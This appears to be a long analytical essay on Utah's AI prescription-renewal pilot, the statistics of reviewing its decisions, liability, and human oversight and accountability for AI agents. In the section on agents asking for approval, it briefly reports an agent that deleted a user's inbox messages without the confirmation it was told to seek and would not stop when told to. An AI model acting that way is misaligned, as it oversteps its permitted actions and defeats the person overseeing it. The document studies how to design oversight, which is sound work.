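IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In April 2018 the FDA allowed its maker to sell it for use without a specialist reading the images.

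The evidence came from the 900-person trial that Sánchez cites. At the detection rate in that trial, the software would miss about 13 of every 100 patients who needed a specialist. It may still be an improvement for people who would otherwise have no eye examination, and a missed problem may be detected later if the patient comes back each year.

The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's results and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic still has to take usable photographs and act on a referral. This division is sensible because a family doctor who can't read retinal images can't catch the software's mistakes. It is also close to what the AMA wants for autonomous AI.

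The eye test covers one disease, and specialists can establish the right answer by grading the same photographs. Renewing prescriptions involves many drugs and diseases, and two competent doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs a blood test first.

### How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic, a New York company, runs the Utah pilot under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The pilot lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

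The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and the office notes in the same memo that a kidney function test is relevant to renewing it.

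A renewal has four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

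The software must refer a case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal, and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

Doctors' involvement shrinks as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
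|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10 per cent of renewals each month | Afterwards |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that relays a Politico report, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement sets it at 250 patients in total. The agreement lists nine classes of drugs, so the reported threshold would have required 2,250 reviews. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug and the renewals were spread evenly across the list, doctors would review about 28 renewals per class and barely more than one per drug.

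According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it can move past phase one, even after reaching the 250th patient. The state can cancel the pilot at any time.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of them, but these consultations were for new complaints, not prescription renewals. The pilot provides the first figures on renewals.

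TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months of the trial. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

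At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and a reviewer would want to know more about 65 of those. The reviewer can hold back those 65 renewals in phase one, but in phase two they would already have gone to the pharmacy.

Many of the 65 might be harmless. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and usually disagreed with the first. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97 per cent of cases, which would mean that neither did in about 22 of the 720. But this count favours the software, because a second opinion could turn an objection into an approval but could not turn an approval into an objection. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors approved, they would probably have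 objected to some.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company wants to reach the next phase, though the doctors may have been honest. Fierce Healthcare also calls the sample small, without giving its size. If the sample were 250 requests, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals, and a 91 per cent agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 86 to 94 per cent.

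The state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is useful because no system could agree with every doctor if the doctors disagree among themselves. But a single agreement rate would not show how serious the disagreements are, and doctors may disagree with each other about cautious choices but with the software about dangerous ones.

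About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with reviewers as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

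In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. But doctors still had to approve every renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026).

The state had meanwhile approved a pilot that goes beyond renewals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that has issued new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels since 5 October. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then checks at least 10 per cent each month. Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's because it chooses the treatment, but a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than one with a blood thinner.

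### What 250 clean reviews would prove

Suppose that doctors review one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and find no dangerous mistakes. If the software makes a dangerous mistake with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives an error rate of about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. This is the highest rate consistent with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 reviews are too few to show that. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent.

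| Reviews with no dangerous mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of seeing no mistake if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (an even share for one drug class) | 10% | 97% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Phase two therefore adds a lot of information, though patients in that phase take the drugs while doctors are still collecting it. Because the agreement counts patients across all classes of drug together, the software could be making dangerous mistakes in up to 10 per cent of renewals for one class even after a perfect phase one, as the first row shows.

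These figures assume that the reviewers notice every dangerous mistake. They see the software's recommendation, so automation bias could affect them as it affected the doctors in Qazi's trial. If they notice only 60 per cent of dangerous mistakes, an error rate of up to 2 per cent is still plausible after 250 clean reviews.

Reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered, so they also couldn't notice anything it had failed to find out. According to the office's memo, Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a full medical record might show a new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a change, the software and the reviewer may both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to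 share their records or have a free video consultation, but it did not want to make either compulsory.

Sampling in phase three has a different weakness. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals a month and makes ten dangerous mistakes. A random 10 per cent sample would include one mistake on average, and in about 35 per cent of months it would include none. A 5 per cent sample would miss all ten in about 60 per cent of months. Over a year, either sample would probably reveal that something was wrong, but doctors would never review most of the affected patients' renewals. Doctronic could find more of the serious mistakes with the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of renewals for risky drugs and a smaller share for low-risk ones such as antihistamines.

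### The doctors' objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a clinician must reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions at every renewal, and that without this review patients may spend years on an outdated treatment.

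The Department of Commerce refused the next day, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addressed the concern about current patients but not the one about phases two and three, when doctors would no longer review every renewal. The department also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it started, and invited the board to examine the data.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, objected in June that agreement between software and reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe. It wants independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or works worse for some groups of patients. Utah's trial has no equivalent of the LumineticsCore trial, in which specialists established the right answer independently of the software. Doctors could run a similar check by examining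 a few hundred patients, with full records and blood tests, before seeing the software's recommendations.

Doctors also use renewals to keep in touch with patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford University, points out that an expiring prescription brings patients in for a visit, where a doctor may find other problems. Automating renewals could remove that opportunity, according to a summary of the commentary (2026). The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician.

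Some objections changed the pilot. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and screening patients for signs of bleeding before renewing several blood thinners. HealthDay reports that the state has dropped two drugs from the list. HealthDay also reports that Nolla met the licensing board before its own pilot began, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

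### The case for renewing without a doctor

Doctronic's main argument is that AI renewals improve access to care. All but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and the office's memo cites an estimate that 22 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider. If such a patient runs out of blood pressure tablets and cannot get a quick renewal, they may go several weeks without treatment.

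Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 American deaths a year. The pilot could prevent only a small share of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, though he counts cost among them.

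The second argument is that existing renewals are often less careful than critics imply. The memo describes clinicians who work through queues of requests with little review of recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency supply of many drugs, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If the realistic alternative is a doctor clicking "approve" between appointments, software that asks every patient about side effects might be safer.

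The office concedes that this comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her in person, and in long-term illness a doctor learns most from changes in test results over time. Doctronic wrote on its blog that renewing a blood pressure drug needs little clinical judgment if nothing has changed in two years (Medical Economics, 2026). That is probably true, but the review is meant to find out whether anything has changed.

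Nobody has compared the software's renewals with ordinary ones. The state could randomly assign eligible patients to renew through Doctronic or in their usual way, then count missed doses, hospital visits and harmful drug reactions in each group. This would measure both the benefit of faster access and the harm from mistakes, whereas how often a reviewer agrees with the software measures neither.

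### The federal position

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and Doctronic remains subject to federal law under the agreement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. In January the agency had declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its remit.

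The FDA could change its position. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later decide that the software needs its authorisation. If the FDA treated the software as a medical device, the exemption for clinical decision support would be hard to claim after phase one, because no doctor would then see a recommendation before it took effect.

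### Who answers for an unsigned renewal

In phase one, the doctor who approves a renewal can explain it and can be sued for a careless approval. In later phases, a renewal may still carry a doctor's name, but the agreement allows this "named prescriber" to rely on the software and never deal with the patient. Utah's licensing division promises not to discipline that doctor for unlawful or unprofessional conduct in this role. It also promises not to act against Doctronic for using its software to authorise renewals without a licence, provided the company keeps to the agreement.

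These promises don't stop a patient from suing. Suppose that in phase three the software renews a man's prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner, without asking about ibuprofen, which he has started taking every day. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and he goes to hospital with a bleeding stomach. The doctor named on the prescription never saw his answers. She is protected from discipline but might still face his lawsuit, which would make her something close to a liability sink. She would bear some blame, because she agreed to put her name on decisions she would not make.

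The pharmacist was the last person who could have stopped the renewal. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, lists the pharmacist's responsibility for AI renewals as an open question. The pharmacist did not see the conversation in which the software should have asked the man about ibuprofen, and had no record of the purchase if he bought it at a supermarket.

Doctronic is in the best position to prevent such a mistake, since it designs the questions and can read the logs. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a doctor. This could help the man, because he might only have to show that a reasonable doctor would have asked about ibuprofen, and not have to find the fault in the software. But the insurance policy doesn't determine which standard a court will apply, and the agreement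 doesn't require Doctronic to keep the policy.

In its memo, the office identified a clause in the company's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the $4 per renewal that Becker's reports, the limit would have been $200 for almost every patient, far less than a hospital stay costs. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The state's slides list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among improvements to the pilot.

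The man may want an explanation as well as money. Doctronic promised to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, but the agreement exempts its software from a rule requiring telehealth providers to give patients their medical records. He might have to sue to learn what the software asked him and why it approved the drug. Before phase two, the state could give patients a right to their logs and make insurance and acceptance of liability conditions of the agreement.

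## AI agents that ask people to approve their work

For each request, Utah's software decides only whether to renew a prescription or refer the patient to a doctor. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps with software tools, such as a records system and email, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The person overseeing it may have to judge dozens of different actions in a single task.

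Suppose a family doctor tells an agent to arrange a kidney referral for a patient whose blood test results are getting worse. The agent could stop to ask for her approval at any of five points.

| What the agent is about to do | What the doctor needs to know to approve it |
|---|---|
| Add the patient's hospital results to her file | Whether they belong to the right patient |
| Order blood and urine tests | Whether another clinic has just done them |
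| Book a CT scan | Whether the scan uses a contrast dye that could harm weak kidneys |
| Put a summary of her history in the referral letter | What the summary leaves out |
| Send the letter | Whether the specialist and the urgency are right |

A mistake at one step can make the later steps look correct. If an agent adds the results of another patient with the same name, the tests, scan and letter that follow will all fit those results. The doctor could notice the mistake at the first approval request if the screen showed a date of birth. By the fourth request, she would be reading a coherent letter that mixes two people's histories.

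The system also has to prevent the agent from acting without approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) therefore recommends that the model only propose actions and that separate software control whether those actions go ahead. In the clinic, the ordering system would refuse any scan the doctor had not approved.

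### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. An agent produces plans, reasoning, tool commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Its overseer is usually also its user, so a doctor who should be checking a referral for mistakes also wants it finished before her next patient. As the approval requests keep coming, she stops reading them closely, which Mitchell et al. call approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the skills she needs to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators.

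The paper adds that training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user's hasty approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version of the agent will be harder to oversee.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Developers report being overwhelmed by volume. One, quoted in research that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites, said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Researchers have also measured how people respond to approval requests. The loss of skill is mostly inferred from other kinds of automation and from studies of people who use AI to write, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in essay writers but did not test whether anyone had become worse at overseeing an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell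 and her co-authors call it "potential".

An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, also cited in the case study, comes closer to testing the claim about skill. People who used coding agents got help completing a first task but understood the code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent. This shows that people learn less about work they delegate, which would make them worse at checking it, but not that they lost any general ability.

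Some overseers never had the skill. The case study describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used an agent to build a healthcare platform she could not have built alone.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise a step in a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough to agents that keep changing.

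### What people do with approval requests

Most of the measurements come from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

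The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved the command, because about 83 per cent did so even early on. They may not have understood it, or may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the figures while replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly.

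Many requests also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Similarly, a doctor asked to approve "order set 14" couldn't judge the request without a list of the tests.

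Developers who review their agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as opening a sensitive file, without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Similarly, a doctor might approve, without reading it, a request that adds the wrong patient's results to a referral letter, and then correct every sentence of the letter.

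Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and for how long developers had used agents. But developers who follow security news may be more aware of their lapses, and so more likely to report them.

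People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often. This shift from being in the loop to being on the loop could be a sensible adaptation when mistakes are easy to undo, or it could be fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

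### Does checking take as long as doing?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, that even a fully alert reviewer may have nothing useful to contribute. When a face-matching program gives an officer a score, she adds what she knows about the case. General-purpose AI, which can attempt almost any task described in words, instead writes the analysis she would have written. To find an error in it, she has to either know the correct analysis already, in which case she didn't need the software, or work it out herself, which is the work the software was supposed to save. They therefore call human-in-the-loop review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks, and want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have evidence of how it behaves there.

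The argument depends on how long a check takes. Let *D* be the time needed to do a task unaided, *C* the time needed to check the software's draft, *f* the share of drafts that need repair and *R* the time a repair takes. The average time saved is:

*D* − (*C* + *f* × *R*)

Relins and Birks in effect claim that *C* is about as large as *D*. This is plausible when the danger is an omission. To find out what a summary of a 300-page case file left out, an officer has to read the file. If she would need 120 minutes to write the summary herself and needs 110 to check the software's version, the software saves her at most 10 minutes. Skipping the check could be dangerous, because a supervisor may later use the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child.

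For other tasks, *C* is much smaller. Suppose the doctor would need 15 minutes to write the kidney referral but can check a draft in 3, and one draft in five needs a 5-minute repair. The agent then saves an average of 11 minutes per letter. She has examined the patient and already knows most of what the letter should say, but the agent spares her from writing it. If the letter links to a blood result, she can also confirm it in seconds, though finding it in the file might have taken much longer.

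A check that takes little effort may miss the errors that matter. Programmers can test code automatically, but Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sometimes judged the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. This reduces *C* by weakening the check.

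People also find it hard to tell whether agents save them time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, though 38 per cent sometimes worked without one because guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task. The survey paper cites an earlier experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved since, but the result is a reason to time the work rather than rely on people's estimates.

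A police force could also check only some of the summaries. If analysts redid one in ten from the original files, the force would keep about nine-tenths of the time saved and learn how often the software omits something important, but it would not correct the errors in the other nine. Relins and Birks also doubt that findings about one use of general-purpose AI carry over to another, so the force would have to repeat the sampling for each kind of document. They are right that a full review of every long analysis can't be both thorough and quick, but that does not rule out quicker checks or sampling.

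### Fewer and better-placed approvals

If people approve too much because they receive too many requests, sending fewer should help. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed the actions it judged safe and asked about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

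| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model screens the actions first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 11 | 67% | 40% |

The screening model requested approval for all seven excessive actions and only three others, but people still approved nearly half of the seven. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions they were supposed to make in advance.

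The experiment is a weak test of fatigue, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the third group instead of at random. Some people may have considered an extra action helpful even though nobody had asked for it. Still, the results suggest that reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people refuse more of the wrong ones.

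Asking people to approve a plan may work better than asking about each action. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, and *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision on the planning stage. This shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach. The doctor could approve a plan for blood tests, an ultrasound and a referral, and the ordering system could then block a CT scan because it wasn't in the plan.

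Requests could also describe effects instead of commands, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. The survey by Wu and colleagues provides some indirect support for this. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. However, this may simply be because careful people check both the changes and the commands.

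### Pauses, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also propose deliberate pauses, such as having the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. That step barely helped the radiologists in Pesapane's study. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that sells agents has a reason to leave the pauses out.

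Rotation and enforced breaks would replace a tired overseer with a fresh one, but Anthropic's figures suggest this might achieve little. If every tester had refused dangerous commands at the early-session rate, they would have stopped about 17 in 100 instead of about 14. Rotation might help more with overseers who are good at the job when fresh.

Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve skill. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 per cent of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, but the survey did not test whether this made them better at overseeing agents.

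An organisation can test whether these measures work by planting known errors in an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this and giving overseers who miss the errors a break or retraining. Kasneci and Kasneci would track the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions. Planted errors are more informative than approval rates because the organisation knows which requests people should refuse. But an employer could use the results to punish staff, which Mitchell and her co-authors recognise as a risk of monitoring reviewers. A hospital would also have to ensure that a planted order could never reach a patient.

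### Approval for steps that are hard to undo

Another proposal, from Kasneci and Kasneci, is to reserve people's attention for the actions that could do the most harm. They would automate low-risk actions, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and add an independent check for high-risk ones.

In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic apply a similar idea, which they call "bounded autonomy", to medicine. A hospital would specify which patients and conditions an agent may handle, and which actions it may take alone. After an operation, for example, an agent could retrieve laboratory results and look for trends, but would have to consult a clinician before changing a drug dose or ordering a scan. The hospital could widen these limits gradually as the agent proved reliable. Dinc and Ardic acknowledge that no controlled trial has compared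 such agents with ordinary decision support.

The proposal requires somebody to sort the actions correctly. Yan tested a language model that classified software tools by what they could do, so that a user's rules would apply to the right ones. Under "never" rules, the model failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11 per cent, but increased the share of harmless tools it interrupted from 4 to 7 per cent. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower in ordinary use.

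Whether an action can be undone can also depend on what happens next. The clinic can delete the wrong patient's results from a file in seconds, but that won't reverse the effects if a specialist has already used them to change a treatment. If the rules classify adding records as low-risk, the agent won't ask the doctor to approve that step, even though she could most easily catch the mistake there. The clinic could instead require a match on name, date of birth and patient number before the agent adds anything. Software can make that comparison every time, and the doctor would only need to look at the records that don't match.

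## Does more automation call for more or less human accountability?

If software compared names and birth dates before adding results to a patient's file, the doctor could approve fewer of the agent's steps, but someone would still have to explain a wrong match to the patient. There are arguments both for making people answer for more as systems do more by themselves and for making them answer for less.

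### The argument for more

1. One design choice in an automated system governs many decisions, so one mistake can harm many people.
2. The system can't answer for its decisions or suffer a penalty, so a person has to answer for them.
3. As software takes over the easy cases, the cases left to people are the hard ones.
4. Therefore, the more a system decides, the more the people behind it should have to answer for.

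To see how scale matters, suppose 500 doctors each choose 200 drug doses a year and get 1 per cent of them wrong. Together they make 1,000 errors, for many unrelated reasons. Software that gets 0.5 per cent of the same 100,000 doses wrong makes 500 errors, but all of them might come from one bad rule about kidney disease.

A defender of the software can object that it injures fewer patients than the doctors did, and that its maker can stop all 500 errors by fixing one rule, while retraining one doctor would prevent about two. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks automation increases the total harm. It is also a reason for the maker to answer for the rule, since pressure on the maker could prevent 250 times as many errors as pressure on one doctor. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the same gain in medical AI's capability can help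 a professional do good better or do harm more efficiently.

The premise that a system can't answer for itself is old. The Blog of the APA post *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that a clinician can't transfer accountability to a system that lacks the capacity for ethical judgment. A hospital can retrain a program or switch it off, but the program can't lose a licence or compensate an injured patient.

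However, a machine's inability to answer for harm doesn't mean that a person should answer instead. Nobody answers for a hospital fire started by lightning. If people insist on finding a culprit for every harm, they may blame whoever was nearest, such as a nurse, who then becomes a liability sink. Software differs from lightning because somebody chose to install it, and that person can at least explain the choice. The machine's inability to answer is therefore a better reason to require an explanation from that person, and perhaps payment, than to blame them.

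*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 article on AI in gastroenterology, holds that responsibility for patient care stays with health professionals and the institutions that deploy AI, whatever the technology. This principle doesn't settle which of them should be accountable, so a doctor and her hospital could both accept it and still blame each other.

The premise about hard cases comes from Bainbridge, who described plant operators left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate. Tambone and colleagues give a medical example in which a child with a heart defect takes several drugs, and software predicts that one of them is likely to cause a harmful reaction. If an equally good drug is available, the doctor should probably switch. If the child needs this drug to stay stable and the alternatives are dangerous, it may be better to continue it and monitor the child closely. Even if the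 software estimated the risk perfectly, the doctor would still have to make the harder decision of whether to switch.

But difficulty usually reduces blame. Most people would judge a doctor less harshly for missing a rare disease than for missing a broken leg. If automation leaves her with only the hard cases, she needs more time and support for each one, and it would be unfair to punish her more severely for getting one wrong. She may have to explain her decisions more fully, though, because the parents of that child will want to know how she weighed the two dangers.

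### The argument for less

1. Institutions make a person answer for each decision in order to prevent errors.
2. A more reliable system makes fewer errors.
3. Reviewers catch few of the errors that remain, and add some of their own.
4. Therefore, as a system becomes more reliable, there is less reason to make a person answer for each of its decisions.

Raj Rattan, an adviser to the Medical Protection Society, expects that as AI improves, clinicians may become the weak link that brings errors into an otherwise reliable system (*Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, 2025). The same applies to human review of any system that is accurate enough, because reviewers would then introduce more errors than they correct. Rattan doesn't think medicine has reached that point, because today's systems are opaque, can inherit bias from their training data and can't fully account for what a patient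 values.

Preventing errors is only one reason to make people answer for decisions. A patient may want an explanation even when the decision is correct. In focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients consistently wanted a doctor to remain responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. The physicians agreed, but pointed out that they don't control how the systems are designed. The patients' wishes deserve some weight, though some patients may want a doctor to be responsible because they assume doctors can catch the software's mistakes.

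A more reliable system makes fewer errors per decision but may make more in total if it is used more often. A system that gets 1 in 100 decisions wrong and makes 10,000 decisions a year produces 100 errors. If its maker improves it to 1 in 1,000 and hospitals then use it for 500,000 decisions a year, it produces 500. Someone also has to show that the system is reliable, which in Utah's case could take thousands of reviews that find no errors. A company that wants to drop the doctor's check because its software is accurate should be held accountable for that claim.

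Some reviewers do better than the premise implies, such as the call workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information about the families. Even a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may make patients safer if she catches the most harmful errors. The premise is most convincing when the system is reliable and reviewers see only what the software shows them, for a few seconds.

### Answering for a system and checking its outputs

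The arguments for more and for less accountability are compatible because the first is about answering for a system and the second is about checking each of its outputs. An airline's head of maintenance answers for engines she has never inspected. A hospital could likewise stop asking doctors to approve every dose and still require the developer and the chief pharmacist to explain the dosing program's errors and face the consequences.

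The tasks partly depend on each other. When doctors stop checking doses, the hospital also loses their overrides, which were one source of information about the program's mistakes. Without audits to replace those overrides, the pharmacist could take responsibility for very little.

People can be accountable for an automated decision even when nobody should check it before it takes effect. An implanted defibrillator, for example, monitors a patient's heart and gives an electric shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill within minutes. Suppose it misclassifies a runner's fast but harmless heartbeat as dangerous and shocks him. A cardiologist might have recognised the error from the recording, but other patients would die if the device had to wait for her approval. The cardiologist still chose the heart rate at which the device acts, the manufacturer tested how well it tells rhythms apart,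 and the clinic reads its recordings at follow-up visits, so the runner can ask each of them to explain their part.

Accountability is harder when an automated system refuses someone care, because it includes checking the individual decision. Suppose an insurer's software refuses a patient two more weeks of rehabilitation, and audits show that its refusals are right 99 per cent of the time. If she asks why she was refused, the insurer can't answer by citing the audits, because they don't show whether her refusal was among the 1 per cent that were wrong. Someone has to read her records to find out, and needs the power to reverse the refusal if it was wrong.

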